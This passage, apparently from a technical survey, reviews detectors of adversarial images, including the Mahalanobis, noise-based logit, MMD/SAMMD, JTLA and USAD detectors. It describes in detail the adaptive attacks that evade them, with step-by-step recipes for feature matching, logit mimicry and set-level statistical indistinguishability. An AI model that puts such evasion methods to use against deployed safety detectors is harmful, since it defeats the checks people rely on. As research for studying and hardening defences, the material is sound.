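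Fort recommended the relative distance as an easy partial remedy, along with averaging the scores of two networks. The relative distance resisted attack much better than the original score in his main test, but it had only a small advantage on SVHN, lost slightly more than the original at low resolution, and did worse with the budget of 8/255. Averaging two networks raised the AUROC of the relative distance under attack from about 69% to 78.6%. (The paper lists the remaining loss as 9.05 points, but its figures before and after the attack, 97.69% and 78.64%, differ by 19.05.) Since Fort chose the step size arbitrarily and used only 30 steps, a better attack could lower all his figures.

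Azizmalayeri and colleagues also altered ordinary images to make them look abnormal, which an attacker could do to make a system reject legitimate inputs. This reduced the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score to 13.6%. When they attacked both kinds of image, the AUROC fell to zero, meaning that every altered abnormal image scored as more ordinary than every altered ordinary one. Adversarial training helped somewhat. In the best of their adversarially trained classifiers, the Mahalanobis score kept an AUROC of 58.6% when they attacked only the abnormal images, but its AUROC before the attack was 78.9%, compared with 99.5% without adversarial training.

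These attacks show that a gradient search can manipulate the distance score effectively, even in the 10 steps that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used. They do not show how hard it is to evade the detector with an adversarial example. An aeroplane shown to a network without an aeroplane class has no correct answer, so the attacker can accept any answer from the classifier and concentrate on the detector.

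### Heavily changed images that keep their label

Ali Borji's attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* uses the classifier only to keep the label correct while the image changes until people can hardly recognise it. The perturbation has a minimum size instead of a maximum. In the main test on CIFAR-10, its average $L_2$ length was about 12, while the usual $L_\infty$ budget allows an $L_2$ length of at most 1.7. Spread evenly, a length of 12 changes each colour value by about 55 brightness levels. The inputs are therefore not adversarial examples as most of this literature defines them.

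Borji used the Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer of an 18-layer residual network, with a threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate on separate clean images. The detector caught every image made by an attack that ignored it. He then added the distance to the attack's loss with a weight $\lambda$. At weights from 0.001 to 0.02, the detection rate was zero, at least 99% of the images kept their label, and the perturbations stayed the same size. Even a weight of 0.001 can matter if the added term is the squared distance, which is around 512 for an ordinary image and higher for a suspicious one.

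The images also evaded a second detector whose means and covariance Borji had estimated from different data. Lee and colleagues had called it a strong assumption that the attacker knows these parameters, because computing them requires the training data. Borji's result suggests that an attacker who has the classifier can use similar data instead. The attack also worked on an adversarially trained network and a small vision transformer, though on the transformer the detector caught only 43% of adversarial images that were not designed to evade it.

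Borji also tested a detector on an earlier layer, which still had a detection rate of 22% when the attack targeted only the distance in the last hidden layer. When the attack penalised the distances in both layers, both detection rates fell to zero. Adding a second distance to the loss was enough to solve this small-scale version of the problem that Lee and colleagues' weighted sum poses.

A variant that estimated a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to withstand the attack, rejecting all the adapted images at every value of $\lambda$. But Borji had set its threshold using the same images he had used to estimate the covariances, and it also rejected 77% of new clean images. With a threshold that rejected about 5% of new clean images, it caught none of the adapted ones. Separate matrices are especially prone to this error. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct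 entries, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so the matrix fits those images too closely and makes their distances misleadingly small.

These results have limited relevance to ordinary adversarial examples because the network already gives the required label at the start, so the attack never has to push the features from one class to another. The attack can also make changes of any size to hide from the detector. For comparison, Borji included ordinary adversarial examples from an oblivious attack, and the detector caught 98% of them, but he did not adapt those examples to the detector.

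### Which versions have been broken

The table lists the versions that researchers have attacked directly.

| Version of the detector | Inputs | Attack by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | Out-of-distribution images, small changes | Fort | Broken at high resolution |
| Last hidden layer | Out-of-distribution and ordinary images, small changes | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Broken |
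| Last hidden layer, shared or separate covariances | Correctly labelled images, large changes | Borji | Broken |
| Two layers, each with its own threshold | Correctly labelled images, large changes | Borji | Broken |
| All residual blocks, with pre-processing | Noise-like images | Lee and colleagues | Not broken |

None of these attacks covers the case for which Lee and colleagues reported their main gain over LID. In that case, the complete detector, with pre-processing and a weighted sum over layers, faces small changes that must also cause a misclassification. The relevant measure would be the share of test images for which some permitted change causes an error that the detector accepts. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) defines such a measure for classifiers that reject low-confidence inputs.

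*Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) comes closest to this case. Its attack moves an adversarial example towards the nearest clean image of a different class in feature space. It fooled LID up to 72% of the time and a detector the paper calls MDA, apparently the Mahalanobis one, up to 80% of the time. How far the 80% figure applies to the complete detector depends on which layers MDA used, whether it included pre-processing, and how much the attack changed the images.

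Cohen and colleagues designed a white-box attack to evade their own detector by keeping an image's features close to those of certain training images. Under this attack, the accuracy of the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.7% to 92.3%, but this is not evidence of robustness because the attack contained no term for the Mahalanobis distance. An attack aimed at one component often has little effect on another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured this on an adversarially trained network with a different detection score. Attacking the classifier reduced its accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector's AUROC at 81.3%. Attacking the detector reduced the AUROC to 54.4% and left the accuracy at 77.7%.

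*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* describes the Mahalanobis detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks, citing earlier work. The evidence supports this for the distance in a single layer. It is reasonable to expect the same of the complete detector, since every part of its score provides a usable gradient and an attack that matches a real image's features in all layers at once would lower all the distances. The published attacks do not show how large a perturbation that would take.

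## Detectors that measure how logits react to noise

Kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance score the features of an input as it arrives. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) instead added random noise to the input and measured how the logits changed. Networks tolerate random noise well, so the logits of an ordinary image should change little. Roth et al. conjectured that an adversarial perturbation is more fragile because it depends on the exact pixel values, so noise should partly undo it and move the logits back towards the true class.

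### The noise test

Let $c$ be the class that the network assigns to $x$, and $j$ any other class. The detector measures how much of its lead over $j$ the predicted class loses under random noise $\eta$:

$$g_j(x) = \left[Z(x)_c - Z(x)_j\right] - \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[Z(x+\eta)_c - Z(x+\eta)_j\right].$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector standardizes this loss. It uses the mean $\mu_{c,j}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{c,j}$ of the same quantity among training images of class $c$, and rejects the input if, for any $j$,

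$$\frac{g_j(x) - \mu_{c,j}}{\sigma_{c,j}} \ge \tau_{c,j}.$$

Suppose the network classifies an image as a frog, with a logit of 12 for "frog" and 8 for "truck", and noise reduces the difference from 4 to an average of 0.5, a drop of 3.5. If the drop for this pair normally averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 3.5 is 5 standard deviations above the mean, which is very unusual. For a pair such as cat and dog, with a mean drop of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the same drop would be only 1 standard deviation above the mean.

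The test also measures features, because each logit is a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer. If $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$ and $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, then $g_j(x)$ equals $(w_j - w_c) \cdot \mathbb{E}_\eta[\phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)]$, which measures how far noise moves the features, on average, in the direction that favours $j$ over $c$.

Roth and colleagues used several kinds and strengths of noise, drew 256 samples of each, and combined the separate tests by vote. They also trained a logistic regression on the standardized losses to guess the true class of a rejected image. Noise alone would not have recovered that class, because its probability rose faster than that of any other class but never became the highest.

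The detector caught at least 99.6% of adversarial examples from an oblivious attack with 20 steps of projected gradient descent on each of five ImageNet networks, at false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The attack had an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the same attack with a budget of 8/255, together with those of an adaptive attack by the same team.

| Network | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack | Accuracy after correction, adaptive attack |
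|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 99.1% caught at 0.2% false positives | 71.4% at 4.5% | 56.0% |
| 7-layer convolutional | 95.0% at 0.8% | 75.5% at 2.8% | 56.6% |
| 4-layer convolutional | 93.8% at 1.4% | 81.3% at 4.1% | 56.5% |

The adaptive attack followed Carlini and Wagner's method for attacking dropout. At each step, it averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would persist under noise. Roth and colleagues also tried differentiating through the statistical test, but averaging worked better. The detector missed 29% of the attacks on the wide residual network, although they state in their introduction that even an attacker aware of the defence cannot evade it. The drop in detection is also larger than the reported figures suggest, because they set looser thresholds for this test. After correction, the wide network's accuracy was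 about the same as the 55.2% that an adversarially trained version reached against the ordinary attack. Its accuracy on clean images was higher, at 91.7% compared with 87.3%.

### Why averaging over noise was not enough

The recipe suited the dropout detector, which measures only how much random versions of the network disagree. The noise test instead compares the predictions made with noise to the one made without it, and an image can fail even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

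Tramèr and colleagues made this clear by treating the two bracketed leads in $g_j$ separately. The loss is large if the predicted class does badly under noise, but also if its lead without noise is abnormally large to begin with. These invented figures illustrate the cases:

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Closest adversarial example | 0.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
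| Projected gradient descent | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| The same, averaged over noise | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Adversarial example with ordinary logits | 4 | 3 | 1 |

An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops at the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Projected gradient descent keeps increasing the wrong class's lead for as long as it runs. Averaging over noise makes that lead more stable, but the objective doesn't limit it to an ordinary size. Tramèr and colleagues considered the original adaptive test insufficient because it dealt with the attack's randomness without changing the attack's objective.

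Roth and colleagues measured a mean $L_2$ distance to the nearest decision boundary of 0.37 for their adversarial examples and 0.27 for natural images. They concluded that a difference in distance to the boundary could not explain why the adversarial examples were detectable. The measurements do rule out unusual closeness as the explanation, but the adversarial examples were on average farther from the boundary than natural images, as one would expect if the attack had made the network overconfident.

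### Copying the logits of a real image

To get a lead of ordinary size, Tramèr and colleagues copied one. They picked a benign image $x_t$ from another class $t$ and used projected gradient descent, within the budget of 8/255, to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

If the match is close, the network assigns $x'$ to the same class as $x_t$ with about the same confidence. The objective doesn't include the detector's score and has no weight to tune.

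This attack fooled the wide residual network for CIFAR-10 every time, in a test that used the code Roth and colleagues had released. The detector caught 17% of the adversarial examples when it used one source of noise and 10% when it combined ten. The version with ten sources took more computation, because it ran the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image.

Matching the logits at $x'$ does not determine the logits at $x' + \eta$, which can explain the remaining detections. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the logit-matching objective over random noise, much as Roth and colleagues had averaged the classifier's loss. The new attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. It can fall this low because the test rejects only unusually large losses under noise. An image whose noisy and noiseless logits both match those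 of $x_t$ loses almost nothing, so the test is less likely to reject it than a typical clean image.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). Their Logit Mimicry Attack searches for adversarial examples whose logits resemble those of benign images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a 56-layer residual network, against both the statistical test and a stronger version that applies a trained classifier to the logits. The statistical test's published detection rate was 99% at a 1% false positive rate. Under the attack, the detection rate was below 2.2% for the statistical test and below 1.6% for the trained classifier, even at a 5% false positive rate.

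Hosseini and colleagues also retrained the second detector on examples of the mimicry attack, but an attacker who targeted the new version could still evade it, and repeated rounds of retraining did not make it robust. They concluded that the statistics of logits cannot reveal adversarial examples. That is a broad claim to base on one network and one dataset, and adversarially trained networks may be an exception. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier found it hard to give an image the logits of another class on such networks. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect logit matching to fail on them, but leave open how well the noise test would work.

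Roth and colleagues' correction step uses only a few numbers per image, and those numbers depend on random noise. They suggested that this would make the step hard to attack, but having few inputs helps the attacker, who has only ten logits to control when there are ten classes. The attacker can handle the noise by averaging over samples.

### Adding a check for overconfidence

In 2019, Hu and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for abnormal confidence. To pass, an image must keep roughly the same class probabilities under Gaussian noise, and a gradient attack must be able to change its label within a limited number of steps. The first test catches attacks that stop at the decision boundary. The second rejects images that are too far from the boundary, so it catches attacks that simply maximise confidence.

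Hu and colleagues tested the detector against an attack that minimised a sum of four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term would dominate, because the sum had too few weights to balance them. They also noticed that, at a budget of 0.1, an attack using cross-entropy loss succeeded only 8.5% of the time and one using the logit margin over 32%, although the two losses usually give similar results. The attack code omitted the sign operation from projected gradient descent, so its steps became tiny wherever the gradient was small, and the cross-entropy gradient of a confident network can be $10^{-5}$ or less.

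Their replacement attack uses no combined loss:

1. Run 100 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent to get a high-confidence adversarial example.
2. Test a point halfway along the straight line between this example and the original image.
3. If the point withstands noise but lies too far inside the wrong class, move back towards the original. If it is close enough to the boundary but noise changes the prediction, move towards the adversarial example.
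4. Keep halving the interval until the point passes both tests. If a point fails both, start again with a new adversarial example.

This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images. An image can pass both tests, as ordinary images do. A network usually classifies an ordinary image correctly under random noise, but a small perturbation chosen by an attacker changes its label.

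### Matching the features of one image

Logit matching is a special case of the attack that Sabour and colleagues had developed before any of these detectors appeared. They start from a source image $x$, choose a real image $x_g$ of another class as a guide, and pick a layer $\ell$. The attack then solves

$$\min_{x'} \ \|F^\ell(x') - F^\ell(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \delta.$$

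The attack's objective does not include the class label, but the attack usually changes the label. On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, Sabour and colleagues matched the source image's last hidden layer to the guide image's for 100 random pairs, with changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255. The network never gave the altered image its source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases.

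The features were also ordinary by several measures. On average, the attack reduced the distance to the guide in the last hidden layer to 12% of its original value. In 71% of cases, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, and in 95% it shared at least two of them. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian to the features around each guide. It described the altered images well but did not describe adversarial examples made in the usual way, by targeting a label.

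Matching the features of a real image defeats any detector that reads only the matched layer. Such a detector computes its score as $D(x) = h(F^\ell(x))$, where $h$ may be a density, a distance or a second network. If the altered image $x'$ and the real guide image $x_g$ satisfy $F^\ell(x') = F^\ell(x_g)$, then $D(x') = D(x_g)$, so the detector can reject the altered image only by rejecting the real one. Every later layer works from the output of layer $\ell$, so the classifier also gives the same answer for both images. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector accepts 95% of real images, and a white-box attacker can choose one of these as the guide.

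In practice the match is only approximate, and a sensitive score can magnify the remaining error. If the guide lies at the class mean, for example, an error of 0.1 in a direction with a variance of 0.0001 adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. An attacker can respond by weighting such directions more heavily in the matching objective.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much the choice of target logits matters when attacking OpenMax, a detector of this type. OpenMax replaces a network's softmax layer, compares an input's logits with the mean logits of each class, and can label the input "unknown". They attacked eight ImageNet photographs, trying to reach each of the 999 wrong classes within 500 steps. When they aimed for a logit of 100 for the target class and −100 for all others, they reached between 64.5% and 91.0% of the classes, depending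 on the photograph. When they aimed for the mean logits of the target class, they reached between 97.2% and 100%. The extreme target had worked at least 99.3% of the time without OpenMax, so the detector's apparent resistance came mostly from the attack's use of unnatural logits.

Feature matching does not always succeed. On handwritten characters and low-resolution images, including some from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sabour and colleagues sometimes needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Earlier layers were also harder to match. With the same limit of 10 brightness levels, the attack reduced the distance in CaffeNet's second convolutional layer only to 66% of its original value. Logits may be an easier target because there are few of them. On a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the attack worked readily on the logits but often failed on the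 last hidden layer.

An altered image that matches its guide image at one layer also matches it at later layers, but not necessarily at earlier ones. Sabour and colleagues measured the units active for both the source and the altered image as a share of those active for either. The overlap was 78% in the first convolutional layer, 60% in the third, 33% in the fifth and 12% in the last hidden layer. The altered image therefore resembles its source early in the network and the guide only near the end, and a detector that uses several layers could pick up this mismatch. An attack that matches only the logits gives a detector even more to use. In a network with 512 features in the last hidden layer and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits, and the attack does nothing to keep the features typical in those directions. According to the survey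 *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), adversarial examples that are indistinguishable from clean images at one layer may stand out at others, which is why Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed an attack on all layers at once.

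## Attacks that match the features of real images in every layer

Besides scoring every layer, a defender can examine many inputs together, because a deviation too small to notice in one image may show up in the average over a hundred. SAMMD, which compares whole sets of inputs, and JTLA, which scores single inputs in all layers, both did well in their designers' adaptive tests. Kaya and colleagues designed their attack to defeat both approaches. It makes a batch of adversarial examples whose features in every layer follow nearly the same distribution as those of real images.

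### A distance between two sets

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of points differ. It relies on a kernel $k$, a similarity score that is 1 for two identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $x$ and $x'$ are random members of the first set, and $y$ and $y'$ are random members of the second, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

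The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets follow the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose the features of ordinary images form two distant clusters of equal size, and all the suspicious inputs fall in the first cluster. Two ordinary images share a cluster half the time, so their average similarity is about 0.5. The average similarity is about 1 between two suspicious inputs and about 0.5 between a suspicious input and an ordinary image, so the squared MMD is about 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Each suspicious input lies among ordinary images, so a density or distance score would accept it, even though the set as a whole is clearly unusual.

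Two sets of ordinary images also differ slightly by chance, so the defender uses a permutation test to set a threshold. The defender pools the two sets being compared, splits the pool at random into two new sets, computes the MMD again, and repeats this many times. If the original MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the defender rejects the whole suspicious set. This gives a false positive rate of about 5%, measured over clean sets rather than individual clean images.

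In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse and colleagues ran this kind of test on raw inputs rather than a network's features. For a neural network on MNIST, 50 images from a single-step attack were enough for the test to reject the set in all 200 repetitions, while an attack that changes only a few pixels required 100. But the test responds to any change in the distribution. Mirroring the digits raised the MMD from 0.105 to 0.306, slightly more than a single-step attack with a perturbation of 0.07 did.

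Carlini and Wagner found that the test failed to detect their own oblivious attack, both with 100 MNIST images and with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks could defeat their approach.

### From pixels to features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that the test had failed because researchers had misapplied it. A Gaussian kernel on pixels is a poor measure of similarity between photographs, and nobody had tuned its bandwidth. Shuffling also requires independent inputs, and several images made from one photograph are not independent.

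Their version, SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), uses the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \left[(1-\epsilon_0)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \epsilon_0\right] q(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ gives the features of the last hidden layer, $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and $q$ is one on the pixels. The constant $\epsilon_0$ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. Together with $q$, it ensures that the test can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. SAMMD uses half of the suspicious set to choose the bandwidths and $\epsilon_0$ that make the MMD largest relative to its standard deviation, then tests the other half. A resampling method that allows for dependent inputs replaces the shuffling.

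SAMMD is very good at detecting oblivious attacks. Kaya and colleagues found that 30 examples from projected gradient descent were enough for it to detect the attack every time. Gao and colleagues also tried the MMD test on local intrinsic dimensionality scores and on Mahalanobis distances, but both versions rejected sets of clean images far more often than the intended 5%.

Gao and colleagues argued that an attacker cannot target SAMMD directly, because it tunes its kernel on part of the data under test, so their adaptive attack targeted a version with a fixed kernel. When the attack minimised only the test statistic, 89% of the images fooled the classifier. When it also maximised the classifier's loss, only 61% did. SAMMD still detected both sets, and Gao and colleagues concluded that attacking the test makes the examples less able to mislead the classifier. But adding a term that rewards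 misclassification should not make misclassification rarer, so the drop suggests that the attack was poorly optimised. Tuning the kernel also offers little protection in principle, because no bandwidth can reveal a difference between adversarial and real images if their features match.

### The statistical indistinguishability attack

Kaya and colleagues used the MMD itself as a loss, since it has a gradient with respect to the pixels. Let $X_0$ be a batch of original images $x_j$, $\Delta$ the set of their perturbations $\Delta_j$, and $T_j$ the wrong class chosen for image $j$. With $X_g$ for a guide set of real images and $\mathrm{MMD}_i$ for the discrepancy between features in layer $i$, the attack solves

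$$\min_{\Delta}\ \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\, X_0+\Delta) + \sum_{j} L(x_j+\Delta_j,\, T_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta_j\|_\infty \le 0.03.$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the attack favours hiding over misclassification. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Take 250 images and choose a random wrong class for each.
2. Draw three guide sets of real images, with the same mix of predicted classes as the targets.
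3. In every layer, compute the MMD between the batch and each guide set, and average over the three sets to avoid fitting the peculiarities of one.
4. Add the classification loss, take a gradient step on all 250 images at once, and clip each image to its budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 200 steps.

The MMD formula shows why the attack has to change the images together. To lower the MMD, the attack raises the similarity between adversarial and guide images, which pulls each adversarial image towards real ones. It also lowers the similarity among the adversarial images, which keeps them from crowding around the guides that are easiest to reach. An attack on one image at a time does nothing to spread the images out. In the example with two clusters, it could leave every image in the first cluster, while the joint attack would lower the MMD by spreading them over both.

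To see how much the choice of layers matters, Kaya and colleagues attacked a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They grouped the network into 17 layers and ran a separate MMD test in each, using sets of 100 inputs. When the attack matched features only in the last hidden layer, SAMMD detected just 1% of the sets, but the tests in layers up to the 14th still detected between 80% and 100%. Matching only layer 5 reduced detection there to 3%, but the images' features in layer 14 were unusual enough for the test to detect every set.

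When the attack matched features in all layers at once, 97% of the images were classified as their target class, and the detection rate was 0–3% in every layer. The weight $\gamma$ controlled the trade-off. The table gives SAMMD's detection rate on 300 adversarial images after tuning on another 300.

| $\gamma$ | Images that reach the target class | Sets detected by SAMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
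| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

At $\gamma = 32$, the detection rate is barely above the 5% false positive rate that the test allows. The attack also worked on two other network designs and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Across the six combinations of network and dataset, at least 94% of the images reached their target, and no single layer's test detected more than 9% of the sets. SAMMD's highest detection rate was 28%, on one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

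A detector that used a different statistic did no better. Kaya and colleagues trained a classifier to tell adversarial features from real ones in each layer, using 300 examples, and tested whether its accuracy on 300 more was above chance. This test detected at most 6% of the sets, so the attack was not just exploiting a quirk of MMD.

### One guide image is not enough

Matching each adversarial example's features to those of a single guide image, as Sabour and colleagues did, can defeat a detector that checks one input in one layer. Kaya and colleagues found that this method fails against tests on sets of images. When they extended it to all layers, 99% of the images reached their target class, but the layers' tests detected 78% of the sets on average, and the most sensitive layer's test detected all of them. An error too small to matter much in one image can become detectable when many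 images share it.

Matching a guide image in every layer is difficult partly because an image close to the guide in one layer may be far from it in another. To measure this, Kaya and colleagues ranked photographs of horses by their distance from each photograph of a ship, separately in each layer. The rankings in layers 2 and 5 had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with only 0.16 for layers 2 and 14. No single horse is therefore the closest match to a ship throughout the network.

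The attack on whole sets avoids this problem because it doesn't tie an adversarial image to the same guide in every layer. In one example, Kaya and colleagues altered a photograph of a candle so that the network classified it as a bow tie. The real image with the closest features was an orange in layer 7, a lampshade in layer 12 and a bow tie in layer 17. The closest match also changes between layers for real photographs. For an unaltered sports car, it was a teapot in layers 2 and 7.

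However, the objective compares distributions one layer at a time, so an image could have typical features in layer 7 and typical features in layer 12 that rarely occur together. A detector that learned which combinations are normal might still detect such an image.

### Detectors that judge one input at a time

Kaya and colleagues also ran four single-input detectors on the same adversarial examples, without adapting the attack to any of them. The detectors were the kernel density score, I-Defender, JTLA and the Odds detector, which measures how logits change under noise.

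*Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties* (Zheng and Hong, 2018) describes I-Defender, which models the hidden features that a classifier produces for natural images. The version that Kaya and colleagues tested models each class as a mixture of Gaussians in the last hidden layer, and rejects an input whose features have a low likelihood under this mixture. Unlike the single Gaussian behind the Mahalanobis distance, a mixture can describe a class whose features form several clusters.

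Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, built JTLA on the class labels of an input's nearest neighbours. In each layer, it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and counts how many belong to each class $i$. It then compares these counts $k_i$ with the shares $\pi_i$ that are normal for images with the same predicted class:

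$$T = \sum_i k_i \log \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}.$$

Suppose the neighbours of images classified as frogs are normally 90% frogs and 10% trucks. An input with 18 frogs and 2 trucks among its 20 neighbours scores 0, and one with 10 of each scores 10.2. JTLA turns the score into a p-value, the share of ordinary images that score at least as high. One version does this for every layer and every pair of layers, then combines the results. JTLA repeats the calculation for each other class the image might really belong to. An input is most suspicious if its neighbours are unusual for its predicted class and typical of another.

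The table compares the feature-matching attack with an ordinary attack, projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.02. It gives the false positive rate at the threshold where each detector catches 95% of adversarial examples, so a higher rate is worse for the defender and 95% is no better than guessing. The partial AUROC covers only false positive rates below 20% and is scaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

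| Detector | False positives, ordinary attack | False positives, matching attack | Partial AUROC, ordinary → matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% | 0.75 → 0.53 |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% | 0.77 → 0.61 |
| Odds | 56% | 88% | 0.71 → 0.65 |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% | 0.62 → 0.60 |

Even against an ordinary attack, none of the four detectors would have been usable at a 95% detection rate. The best, I-Defender, had to reject a third of clean images to reach that rate. The feature-matching attack weakened Odds somewhat less than it weakened kernel density or I-Defender, probably because, unlike the logit-matching attack that had defeated Odds, it did not average over noise.

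JTLA's figures provide little evidence about the matching attack, because the detector already did so poorly against ordinary attacks that its score had little room to fall. Its weakness depended on the kind of ordinary attack, and its partial AUROC was above 0.9 against one that looks for the smallest perturbation. Raghuram and colleagues tested it with projected gradient descent at a budget of only 1/255, about a fifth of the budget in the table, and with Carlini and Wagner's attack at a confidence of zero. JTLA may therefore have the same difficulty with high-confidence examples as the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

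In Raghuram and colleagues' adaptive attack, too, a lower loss did not always mean a better chance of evasion. The attack replaced the neighbour counts with smooth Gaussian weights, added them up over all layers, and tried to raise the total for the target class relative to the total for the original class. But JTLA checks each layer separately. An input with ten neighbours from each class in each of two layers has the same totals as one with twenty from one class in the first layer and twenty from the other class in the second, but JTLA scores the two inputs very differently.

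Kaya and colleagues did not include the complete Mahalanobis detector, so their comparison does not show how well it resists an attack on all layers. Of the methods they compared, JTLA's test on pairs of layers comes closest to checking for unusual combinations of features, but JTLA's poor baseline makes this a weak test of that idea.

### Hiding images that do not belong to any class

The same attack can also hide images unlike those the network was trained on. ReAct, an out-of-distribution detector by Sun and colleagues, caps the activations in the last hidden layer to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones more clearly, then computes a score from the resulting logits. Kaya and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. At a detection rate of 95%, the cap lowered the false positive rate from 24% to 19%. After the attack matched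 the house numbers to CIFAR-10 images with a budget of only 0.01, the false positive rate was 95%, the same as guessing.

In another test, the attackers used the attack to conceal a change in the data. A set detector had detected the change every time photographs of Boeing 747s replaced photographs of Boeing 737s. After the attack matched the features of the 747s to those of the 737s, the detector never detected the change, even with 300 images. For this test, the attackers dropped the classification loss, so the attack only had to match the features.

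### Where the attack leaves traces

Adversarial and real features match closely but not exactly, and a large enough sample reveals the difference. With 2,000 adversarial images, half for tuning and half for testing, SAMMD detected 78% of the sets at a false positive rate of 4%. The best single-layer test detected 27% with 1,000 images, at a false positive rate of about 8%. All these tests had detected ordinary attacks perfectly with 50 images. Kaya and colleagues doubt that a real defender would have thousands of adversarial examples from one attack.

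Matching features hides adversarial examples much less well when the attacker has no access to the defended network, but it still helps. Kaya and colleagues made matching examples on one residual network and transferred them to another of the same design, where 46% reached the target class. When the examples were tested in sets of 100, the most sensitive layer's test detected 84% of the sets, compared with 3% when the attacker had access to the defended network. For ordinary adversarial examples with a similar success rate, that layer's test detected every set, and the average detection rate across layers was 82%, compared with 20% for the transferred matching examples.

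Adversarial training also limits the attack. On an adversarially trained network with a budget of 0.03, only 42% of the matching attack's examples succeeded, and SAMMD detected 37% of the sets when it tested 300 images at a time. Projected gradient descent had the same success rate, so the low rate came from the network's robustness, not from the attempt to avoid detection. SAMMD detected projected gradient descent every time. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased the matching attack's success rate to 82% but SAMMD's detection rate only to 46%.

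### USAD and its adaptive test

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD mainly notices shifts in the centre of a distribution and is less sensitive to changes in its spread. Their detector compares two sets of features from the last hidden layer using two measures:

- **Variance discrepancy** compares how widely the features of each set spread. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between two members of the set, and the measure is the squared difference between the two sets' values of $V$. In the earlier example with two clusters, the ordinary images have a spread of 0.5, the suspicious inputs have a spread of 0, and the measure is 0.25.
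- **Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** examines how features react to noise. The detector makes 200 noisy copies of each input, computes the covariance matrix of their features, and uses an MMD to compare the matrices from the two sets.

USAD combines the measures, accounting for their correlation on clean data, and sets its threshold with a permutation test. Given sets of ten images, it detected projected gradient descent attacks with a budget of 4/255 every time, while SAMMD detected them 29% of the time.

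Those sets contained only adversarial examples. An attacker can also avoid detection by mixing a few adversarial examples with ordinary inputs. In sets of 50 images, 80% of them clean, SAMMD's detection rate was 5%, about the same as its false positive rate. USAD's rate was 35%, while variance discrepancy alone reached 78%, so combining the measures can detect fewer attacks than using the better one alone.

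For the adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues maximised

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i+\zeta_i,\, c_i) - \mathrm{STAT}\left(D,\, \{x_i+\zeta_i\}\right),$$

where $D$ is the set of original images $x_i$, $c_i$ are their true classes, $\zeta_i$ are the perturbations, and STAT is the detector's own statistic. The table gives the detection rates under the ordinary and the adaptive attack.

| Statistic | 10 inputs, ordinary → adaptive | 50 inputs, ordinary → adaptive |
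|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% → 19% | 100% → 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% → 39% | 100% → 91% |
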